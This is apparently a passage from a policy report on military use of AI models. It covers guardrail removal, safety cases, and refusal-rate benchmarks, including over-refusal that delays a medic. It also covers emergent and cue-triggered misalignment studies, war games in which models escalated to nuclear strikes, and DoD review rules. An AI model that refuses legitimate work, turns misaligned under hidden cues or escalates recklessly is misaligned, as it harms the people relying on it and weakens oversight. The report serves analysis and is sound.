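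The military's own rules may limit use more than the suppliers' guardrails do. Military Times reports that Navy guidance prohibits users from entering personally identifiable or health information. If sailors follow it, they cannot use the platform to build profiles of named people, even if the models would allow it. Officials also say they do not intend to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. In February, Albergotti suggested that ChatGPT's lack of top-secret clearance could keep it out of many military uses, but OpenAI reached its classified agreement about two weeks later.

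### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

Microsoft was in a much better position when it acted against an Israeli military unit in September 2025, because it ran Azure, the cloud service the unit was using. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

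The company had not discovered this itself. In May, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the August reports, Microsoft began another review with an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Brad Smith, the company's president, said they did not read the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records contained evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions to cloud storage and AI services.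 It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft confirmed a suspicion and withdrew the services without examining any recordings. But it acted only after journalists had told it where to look, and Smith credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft's services.

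Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude Gov. It did not host the model, so it had no storage records to check and could not switch off a deployed copy. Journalists would also struggle to provide the first warning, because a source who reveals how the US military uses a classified system risks prison. A cloud company that hosts models on a classified network might have billing and storage records, but these show how much a command uses the service, and little about why. Unless OpenAI's cleared staff can see enough to notice misuse themselves, OpenAI is no better placed than Anthropic was.

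## What changes in the safety analysis when guardrails are removed at the customer's request?

When a customer has guardrails removed, the published safety evidence for the original model no longer fully applies to the altered one. The altered model may still be safe enough for military work, because its users and setting also differ from the public version's, but someone has to show this with new evidence. There are serious reasons to remove guardrails, since a refusal in the middle of an operation can lead to deaths. But experiments, mostly on small open models, suggest that removing refusals can also affect a model's accuracy and how it makes decisions.

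### The safety case for an altered model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a frontier model, the developer usually starts by assessing what the model can do, including how much it could help someone cause serious harm if it had no safeguards. The developer then tests how often the safeguards stop people from getting that help, and uses both results to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether to release the model.

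Suppose a model can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs a water treatment plant. Testers try 500 times to get this help from the public version, and the safeguards stop them 490 times. The developer might reasonably release the model, because most attackers would fail and it could ban anyone who kept trying. If a customer then has the safeguards removed, the model can still find the flaws, but the 490 blocked attempts are no longer evidence that attackers would fail. The developer's original case for release therefore doesn't apply to this version.

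The same goes for a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. It describes the tested version and its safeguards. A government version can differ even when nobody has asked for refusals to be removed. For example, test results that depend on commercial Claude's monitoring would overstate Claude Gov's protection, because Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything.

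The customer has its own evidence from tests that cloud providers and the DoD run on each new Claude model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with other baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. The developer's public tests and the customer's tests may therefore cover different versions of the model, and a good result on one version does not carry over to the other.

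Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A framework clearly covers a government version only if it mentions such versions or has a rule for altered models. A general commitment about "our models" leaves open whether a version with fewer refusals counts as a new model that needs new tests. Readers can check whether a framework or system card names the version and lists the safeguards that were active during the tests.

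How much of the existing evidence still applies depends on which guardrail is removed. Switching off a filter doesn't change the model, so earlier measurements of its abilities and accuracy still apply. Removing trained refusals does change the model, so someone has to measure again both its accuracy and what it refuses.

A safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm can still hold after either change. If a model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon even when it complies with a request, its safety in that respect never depended on refusals. The developer has to establish this by testing a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals can hide an ability. This argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

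### Insiders, commanders and thieves

A public chatbot serves anonymous users, whereas a military model serves authorised users who are identified, hold clearances and have superiors who can punish them. These users probably make fewer improper requests as a result, but each request could do more damage because an insider can combine the model with classified data and military tools.

Refusals designed for strangers are also a poor way to distinguish legitimate insiders from corrupt ones. For example, a developer has good reason to refuse a stranger's request to find gaps in the guard rota at a port. The officer in charge of port security might make the same request as part of routine work, and a corrupt officer might word it identically in order to sell the answer to smugglers. The model would need to know who is asking and why to tell them apart. This is a good argument for relaxing some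 refusals and relying more on access rules and records of use.

The customer that asks for guardrails to be removed also judges what counts as misuse afterwards. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the DoD is the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and Google has reportedly agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request. Like other monitoring that an army runs itself, this arrangement works much better against a soldier who breaks the rules than against senior officials who order something unlawful. Removing a trained refusal takes away one of the few controls that did not depend on those officials, who may have asked for the removal, approved the use and appointed the people who review it.

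When a supplier removes guardrails at the customer's request, the safety analysis loses a check that could fail for different reasons from the customer's own. The supplier's judgement is not necessarily better than the customer's, and the supplier can be wrong about the law.

Another concern is that a copy of the model could be stolen or leaked. A stolen copy of an ordinary model lacks the filters that ran in the supplier's data centre but keeps its trained refusals, whereas a stolen copy of the altered version already complies. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, they want military models to stop refusing legitimate requests, but they also say that such models need state-of-the-art security, even if all the training data was unclassified.

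The added danger is easy to overstate. Open models without refusals are already popular, as Fafuła notes in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), and a skilled thief could probably alter a stolen model without help. An altered copy mainly helps people who lack that skill, especially when the model is much more capable than anything they could download. The number and location of copies also matter, because a few in guarded data centres are easier to protect than hundreds on field computers that an enemy might capture.

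### Responsibility for a failure

Suppose a planner asks an altered model for ten bridges whose destruction would slow an enemy advance. One of the ten also carries the only water main to a town, and the model doesn't mention it. The supplier says the customer wanted a version that raised fewer objections. The DoD says it asked for fewer refusals, not worse answers. Both may be partly right, and the integrator may also have contributed, because it wrote the prompt that was sent to the model when the planner clicked.

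To find out whether the alteration contributed to the failure, investigators would have to run the same request on the unaltered model. If its output includes a warning about the water main, the alteration probably contributed, whereas the same mistake would make the removal of refusals a less likely cause. They can do this only if somebody has kept the original version and recorded which behaviours the supplier removed, who requested the removal, who tested the result and who accepted the remaining risk.

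The DoD clearly made the decision to deploy Claude Gov. But the supplier knows far more than the DoD about how the training changed the model, and a customer can't take full responsibility for side effects that nobody told it about. Under the July 2025 awards, who is responsible depends on what the parties negotiated.

### When a refusal is the danger

A medic treating soldiers after a nerve agent attack asks a model how the agent works and how long its effects last. The model treats this as a question about chemical weapons and declines to answer. The refusal, which the supplier meant to prevent deaths, delays the medic by several minutes, and a patient who could have lived dies. A bomb disposal team that asks how a particular device triggers could face the same problem.

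The US government made a broader version of this argument against Anthropic. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the company's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops on the battlefield". The federal appeals court in Washington later accepted a similar concern about systems that rely on Claude. A tool that stops unexpectedly mid-task can endanger troops even if the supplier means well.

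The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provide less support for the government's position. Anthropic worked to fix the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the court also records as undisputed that, apart from the talks over usage limits, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. This suggests that a supplier can remove many harmful refusals by adapting a model to its users, without removing all refusals.

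FitzGerald and colleagues measured how often public models refuse military requests. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models. Some results, in per cent of requests:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
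| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

A deflection is a vague answer or a change of subject. The researchers think the blank responses came from filters around the model, which a supplier could remove fairly easily for a military customer.

These rates are high even for the most compliant model, but they don't mean that GPT-5.2 refuses 95 per cent of what soldiers ask, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers tested public versions, and newer models have since replaced many of them. EdgeRunner also benefits if buyers conclude that general-purpose models are unsuitable. The questions are private, so most outsiders cannot judge whether all 221 are as legitimate as the company says.

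An academic test had very different results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of them. One question was about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, which is much closer to an exam question than to a request for help with the attack. The researchers had also checked the questions for violent content to avoid setting off safety filters.

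Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked, as the results for DeepSeek R1 show. It answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model that FitzGerald and colleagues tested, yet Johns and colleagues single it out for refusing questions in nine categories. Neither test measures the rate for ordinary military work, which is probably between the two. The few refusals that Johns and colleagues saw tended to be in high-consequence areas, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to cause some of them. Even a model that rarely refuses may therefore do so when the consequences are most serious.

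Both teams set out to ask only legitimate questions, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect refusal score. The "minimal refusal rates" clause that the DoD sought from OpenAI has the same weakness, because a supplier could satisfy it with a model that also helps an officer spy on his neighbours. A useful target would count both the legitimate requests a model refuses and the improper ones it answers.

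### What a filter adds to military review

In this invented example, users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are improper. The supplier's filter stops 90 per cent of the improper requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the proper ones. Military review then stops 80 per cent of the improper requests that reach it.

With both controls, 10 of the 100 improper requests get past the filter and review stops 8 of them, so 2 pass. Without the filter, all 100 reach review and 20 pass. But the filter also blocks 999 of the 99,900 proper requests.

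Keeping the filter therefore prevents 18 improper uses but blocks 999 requests, or about 56 for each improper use. If the blocked requests are mostly maintenance questions that a user can reword in a minute, preventing 18 cases of unlawful surveillance is well worth the inconvenience. If one in a hundred comes from a medic with a dying patient, the filter hinders about 10 medics and may do more harm than good.

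The balance also depends on how well the customer reviews requests. If review stopped 99 per cent of improper requests, the filter would prevent about one improper use and still block 999 proper requests. A customer therefore has a good case for removing the filter if its review is excellent, but not if it is poor. Judging how good military review is requires separate evidence.

The figure of 2 depends on the assumption that reviewers catch the requests the filter misses as reliably as they catch others. That is optimistic, because the requests the filter misses are the hard cases. For example, if an analyst splits an improper search into ordinary-looking questions, both the filter and the reviewer may miss it.

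| Invented assumption | Improper requests that pass with both | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and review miss different requests, as in the first calculation | 2 | 20 |
| Review stops half of what the filter misses | 5 | 20 |
| Review stops nothing that the filter misses | 10 | 20 |
| Superiors order 10 of the 100, and review stops none of those 10 | 2.8 | 28 |

In the second and third rows, review still stops 80 of the 100 improper requests when it works alone, but its 20 misses overlap with the filter's 10. When the overlap is complete, five times as many improper requests pass as the simple multiplication predicted, and the filter prevents only 10 improper uses instead of 18.

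In the last row, the filter's value instead rises, from 18 prevented uses to about 25. Review stops none of the ten requests that superiors ordered, but the filter still stops nine because it doesn't fail for the same reason as the reviewers. A supplier's control is most useful where the customer's own controls are weakest, which may also be where the customer is most eager to remove it.

Removing the filter also makes the review worse if reviewers use the filter's alerts to decide what to read. If the review then caught 50 per cent of improper requests instead of 80 per cent, 50 out of every 100 would pass instead of 20.

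### Does removing refusals affect accuracy and judgement?

Removing trained refusals may affect other things the model has learned. FitzGerald and colleagues measured this on EdgeRunner's military model, which builds on an open model from OpenAI. The original answered 3 per cent of the veterans' questions. An altered version answered 69.5 per cent, but its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2 per cent.

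Removing most of the remaining refusals lowered test scores much more. A version that answered 93 per cent of the questions scored about 14 per cent lower on the military tests and 5.6 per cent lower on general ones. The effect varied widely by subject. In a version that answered about 80 per cent, scores on one test for combat medics barely changed, while scores on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2 per cent. The researchers looked at questions that only the altered model got wrong and found no major pattern. Its reasoning was as long as before but more often incorrect.

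This matters for the argument that refusals lead to deaths. A medic can tell at once when a model has refused and ask someone else, but may not notice when it confidently gives a wrong dose. The refusal test recorded only whether a model answered, so it can't show how many of the new answers were right. EdgeRunner's researchers acknowledge that the losses at very high answer rates are unacceptable. They recommend building military models that never learn these refusals, a recommendation in which EdgeRunner has a commercial interest because it builds military models.

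Removing refusals can change a model's choices and how it expresses doubt, as well as its accuracy. Fafuła compared two open models with versions from which another developer had removed the refusals. All four made weekly bets on whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, for 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused this task, so every difference was a side effect. The altered models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in one altered model and rose in the other.

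The altered models still followed instructions well, so a basic competence check might have missed the change. An overly optimistic model could affect military planning, for example when it compares the risks of two routes. But Fafuła tested the models on share prices, and the work is a draft by an independent researcher. He specified the test for optimism in advance, but the finding on words of doubt came from exploratory analysis.

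*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no such effect on moral judgement. One model went from refusing a quarter of a set of borderline and harmful requests to refusing none, but its score on 48 forced choices between moral options was essentially the same, at 0.73 against 0.75. The results are compatible, because a model can judge moral questions as before and still become more optimistic about uncertain outcomes. Together they suggest that side effects vary with the model, the method and the task, so finding none on one task is weak evidence that there will be none on another.

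### Emergent misalignment

A narrow change could also make a model behave badly in general, which is more worrying. Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes the user had not requested. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

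*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model behaves across a range of questions. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The misbehaviour seemed to depend more on what the examples implied about the assistant than on the code itself.

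That comparison is somewhat reassuring about military versions, because training a model to answer lawful questions from soldiers looks more like the security course than like secretly sabotaging a customer's software. But a later experiment weakens the reassurance. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the security-course examples and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training.

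They found the same pattern when they mixed harmful and harmless training data. The effect was narrow, so ordinary tests can miss it. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was asked to format its answers like code. They trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It always responded normally to a remark about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its responses were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

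The size of the effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relation to model size. Deception rose in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B.

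Their work also exposes weaknesses in how researchers have measured the problem. Most studies ask a few questions and have another model judge the answers, so the result depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, yet discrimination increased. Some apparent misalignment may also be lost competence, since Ministral, the worst performer, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual design.

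All these experiments used flawed training data, such as bad code or bad advice, which a customer who wants fewer refusals has not asked for. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) comes closer to the military case. It tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests. The model scored 7 per cent for misalignment on 44 prompts, because of bad answers in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. A lack of refusals therefore doesn't by itself make a model malicious.

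Such a model may become misaligned more easily when later training goes wrong. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. When they instead trained GPT-4o on examples of wrong answers, the versions with and without safety training ended up about equally misaligned. A military that keeps adapting a refusal-free model would have reason to check the training data and rewards carefully, because a mistake could do more damage than it would in an ordinary model.

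Correcting the model afterwards may not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 harmless examples and still found misbehaviour when the prompts contained cues from the code.

None of these researchers tested a model that a supplier had altered for an armed force, so the rates do not predict how such a model would behave, but they do affect how to test one. If bad behaviour appears mainly when a prompt resembles the altered training, a military version could pass a test made up of general questions about history or boredom. Testers would need to use the formats and vocabulary of real military work, and to compare the altered model with the original on the same requests.

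## Can the military's own testing, legal review and human control replace a supplier's safeguards?

The military's own controls can replace much of what a supplier does to prevent errors and misuse by individual users, if the DoD has enough people and time to run them. They cannot provide a check independent of the DoD's leaders or rule out lawful uses. The DoD's main policy on autonomy covers only weapon systems, so a language model that proposes targets to an officer can be used in war without the senior review that an autonomous drone would need.

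### What the military has that a supplier lacks

A supplier's filter works from the text of a request, while a commander knows where friendly troops are, what the rules of engagement allow and what the operation is meant to achieve. Commanders can also face a court martial for an unlawful order, but AI company employees don't face one for misjudging a filter. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders who use autonomous weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

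President Trump reinforced this approach on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting their legal obligations "at every level of command". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explains that the memorandum moves testing from a voluntary civilian scheme into the national security agencies, with a dedicated test range and independent evaluation. The agencies are to check that a system performs reliably, copes with unexpected conditions, follows the commander's intent and can be shut off when it goes wrong.

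Horowitz, a former DoD official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. He thinks experts from both parties would support making a human chain of command accountable, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

Some of the DoD's rules are specific. Since 8 September, its software teams have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

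### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Suppose a company offers the DoD a drone that searches an area and attacks any enemy radar it finds, without asking an operator. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the drone goes through four stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
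2. Engineers verify the hardware and software, and testers try the drone in realistic conditions.
3. Before the military fields it, senior officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. Lawyers review the finished weapon.
4. Once it is in service, commanders and operators must use it with appropriate human judgement and within the law.

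In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego said these procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographical area, allows people to stop it and resists enemy manipulation (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are mostly exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Whether a weapon gets the senior review therefore depends largely on how the DoD classifies it. Just Security reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. If commanders relaxed those restrictions, such a weapon could become autonomous without any change to its software. The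 deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The 2026 memorandum gave the DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have been published by early December. Horowitz thinks an update makes sense because the technology has changed, but says its value depends on what it contains. Gallego worries that a hurried revision could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths.

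### What a weapons review does

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of new weapons, means or methods of warfare in some or all circumstances. The US has not ratified the protocol, but DoD policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The reviewing lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one does chemical weapons. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at military targets. For the radar-hunting drone, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results. If the drone confuses weather radars at civilian airports with air defences, the lawyers might approve it only for areas without such airports. They review only the weapon and its normal use, so other lawyers still have to advise on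 particular attacks.

A software update can make a legal review out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that a system needs a new review once its functions change beyond a certain threshold. Its author, a lawyer at a defence technology company, wants supply contracts to oblige manufacturers to accept repeated reviews and make any changes the reviews require. Such contracts would give the military's lawyers some leverage over the model itself. The proposal leaves open where the threshold lies, which is hard to settle because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

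### How a targeting model can avoid both reviews

Suppose a language model reads the same radar data and gives an officer a list of sites to bomb. The officer approves the list, and aircraft carry out the attack. If the model mistakes an airport's weather radar for an air defence site, the result could be the same as with the drone. But the model doesn't select and engage targets itself, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't clearly apply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI.

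Article 36 is less clear. Lawyers could argue that software which shapes an attack is a "means" or "method" of warfare, even though it isn't a weapon. But the military may have acquired a general-purpose model as an office tool or an upgrade to an existing intelligence system, without any particular attack in mind. Goussac and Boulanin note that militaries acquire AI in several ways, including as software for use across many capabilities. If an intelligence unit later starts using the model for targeting, the military may not realise that a review is due.

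When a model's use falls outside these reviews, the officer must still follow the law of war, and the DoD can still test any software it buys. But named senior officials don't have to approve or stop the project at set points, as they do under the directive. The revised directive could still close part of this gap, since Gallego asked Hegseth how it would deal with AI that recommends targets.

### Does the DoD have enough testers?

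Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give the DoD assessments of weapons' performance that were independent of the army, navy and air force. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He argued that it duplicated other work and that the change would save about $300 million a year. The services continued their own testing, so the cut mainly weakened the independent check on it.

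The DoD could lose more of this independence. A Senate proposal would create a robotics and autonomy command with authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers close to operators would probably make the tests more realistic, but a command created to field autonomous systems quickly would also have a reason to pass them.

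The best recent evidence on AI projects is a GAO report of 14 October, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed an official from each of 10 projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had found risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the DoD's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The DoD has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage, so these figures can't be generalized to the whole department. They do show that monitoring after deployment is not routine, though the military would need it to replace a supplier's monitoring.

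The division that teaches staff about the tenets was authorised to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO had earlier reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the DoD. The officials GAO interviewed had limited access to data scientists who could evaluate suppliers' proposals and systems, according to ExecutiveGov. The Brennan Center reports that industry leaders now have a larger role in testing and overseeing products in which they have a financial stake. If the DoD lacks experts and relies on suppliers to fill the gap, its testing cannot fully replace the suppliers' judgement.

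The DoD has told its testers to work faster. Under its January strategy, the leading models are expected to be in use within 30 days of public release, Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026). Her article *Governance as a “Blocker”* says the strategy treats testing, security authorisations and contracting as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. She argues that this makes baseline oversight negotiable, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts leave fewer staff able to judge when a waiver is safe.

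The board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, according to GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. It therefore cannot waive tests that Congress has ordered. Directive 3000.09 lacks that protection because it is internal policy.

Delay has dangers too, as Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons emphasises. A base is vulnerable while it waits for an approved way to shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of getting the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These limits are reasonable for a gun or a net launcher, but they would be harder to apply to a learning-based system, because someone has to test it again to find out whether an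 update has changed it materially.

### Fast procurement in Ukraine, the US and the UK

Goussac and Boulanin examined three countries that are trying to buy military AI faster. In Ukraine, military units can order directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance software. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine has unusually strong reasons to buy quickly, because Russian jamming cuts the radio links that ordinary drones need and an advantage may last only months.

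The US tried something similar with its Replicator initiative, which aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The DoD said it would follow Directive 3000.09 and its AI ethics principles. Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how officials would complete those reviews in the shorter time.

Britain has set time limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Each military command has named a senior officer for responsible AI, and a pilot scheme tests AI models against the defence ministry's standards for performance, reliability and security. Yet the ministry does not spell out in its new procurement model how its commitments on responsible AI will affect purchases.

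Goussac and Boulanin could not establish how these countries apply their principles when they buy quickly, so their study does not show that speed has made weapons less safe. They argue that quick, repeated purchasing could even help if officials had to assess responsibility at every stage. They are more pessimistic about verifying machine-learning systems, a technical problem that extra staff would not solve. Engineers can predict how a conventional missile will respond to given inputs, but they struggle to verify a machine-learning system formally, so they have to rely on simulations and trials that can only partly show how it might fail.

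### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested language models in simulated crises. Eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 10 times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. These models are now several generations old.

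Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

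The deadline result matters most for military testing. A team that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have concluded that it was cautious, but a real crisis is likely to have deadlines. More realistic testing would reduce this problem, though testers cannot try every combination of pressures.

The nuclear figures are much weaker evidence about real wars. The designers included nuclear strikes among the options, no real lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction. No armed force is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. People also escalate in war games, so the models' choices need to be compared with human ones. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared model-simulated teams with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed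 in important details. None of these experiments measured how often a model misidentifies targets, for example by listing a hospital as an ammunition depot.

### Can an officer catch the model's mistakes?

The DoD relies on people to check the work of unreliable models. How well this works depends partly on how readily people accept a machine's advice. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew least tended to distrust it slightly, and the most knowledgeable were better balanced. This suggests that brief training could make some officers trust a model more than they should. But the participants were members of the public who did a short online task, so trained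 officers might behave differently.

Human review also depends on how much time officers have to check each target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 400 targets a day and 20 of them are wrong. Five officers working eight-hour shifts have six minutes for each target. If a proper check takes half an hour and catches 16 of the 20 errors, the command needs 25 officers. If the five officers catch only four errors, 16 wrong targets get through, each with a person's approval. A staff working without AI that produced 40 targets a day would make fewer mistaken strikes, at most four, even if one in ten of its targets were wrong.

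Witnesses raised this concern before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress in September. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said an officer may lack the time, information or authority to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked for specialised training and for systems whose decisions people can audit afterwards.

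Human control works as a safeguard only if the command limits the number of AI proposals to what its staff can check. A supplier cannot set that limit through training or a filter, because it doesn't know how many officers are on duty. This safeguard therefore depends on the military, and a supplier's promise of a "human in the loop" adds little.

### What is known about the Iran campaign

The Washington Post reported that Claude proposed targets in Iran, and the military said that people made the final decisions. Both could be true whether officers checked each target carefully or approved long lists in seconds.

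Critics such as Batt suspect the second, but her allegation remains unproven. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the DoD had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The letter expresses a concern, not the findings of an inquiry.

None of this shows that a model's error caused a particular strike, including the one that killed 120 schoolchildren. To find out, investigators would need to know which targets Claude proposed, what information it used, how long officers spent on each proposal and how many they rejected. They would also need to know how often targets that people found without AI were wrong.

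The DoD may have trouble answering these questions even for itself. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that the military has little ability to determine whether AI contributes to improper targeting of civilians. The DoD's inspector general found in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff or had them reassigned. Funding for a platform that managed its data had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A commander who is legally accountable can still escape consequences if nobody has kept the records that would reveal a mistake.

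### Which supplier safeguards can the military replace?

| Supplier's safeguard | Possible military replacement | What the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on tasks the model is not ready for | Realistic testing and senior approval | Models that change faster than testers can work, and uses outside Directive 3000.09 |
| Refusals meant for anonymous users | Clearances, access rules and discipline | Improper requests from people in charge |
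| Monitoring and filters | Logs, filters and reviewers run by the DoD | Misuse that leaders approve, and tricks seen only among commercial users |
| Training against errors | Testing that finds faults, and officers who check outputs | The cause of a fault in a closed model, which the supplier has to correct |
| Ban on certain lawful uses | None | Everything the law permits |

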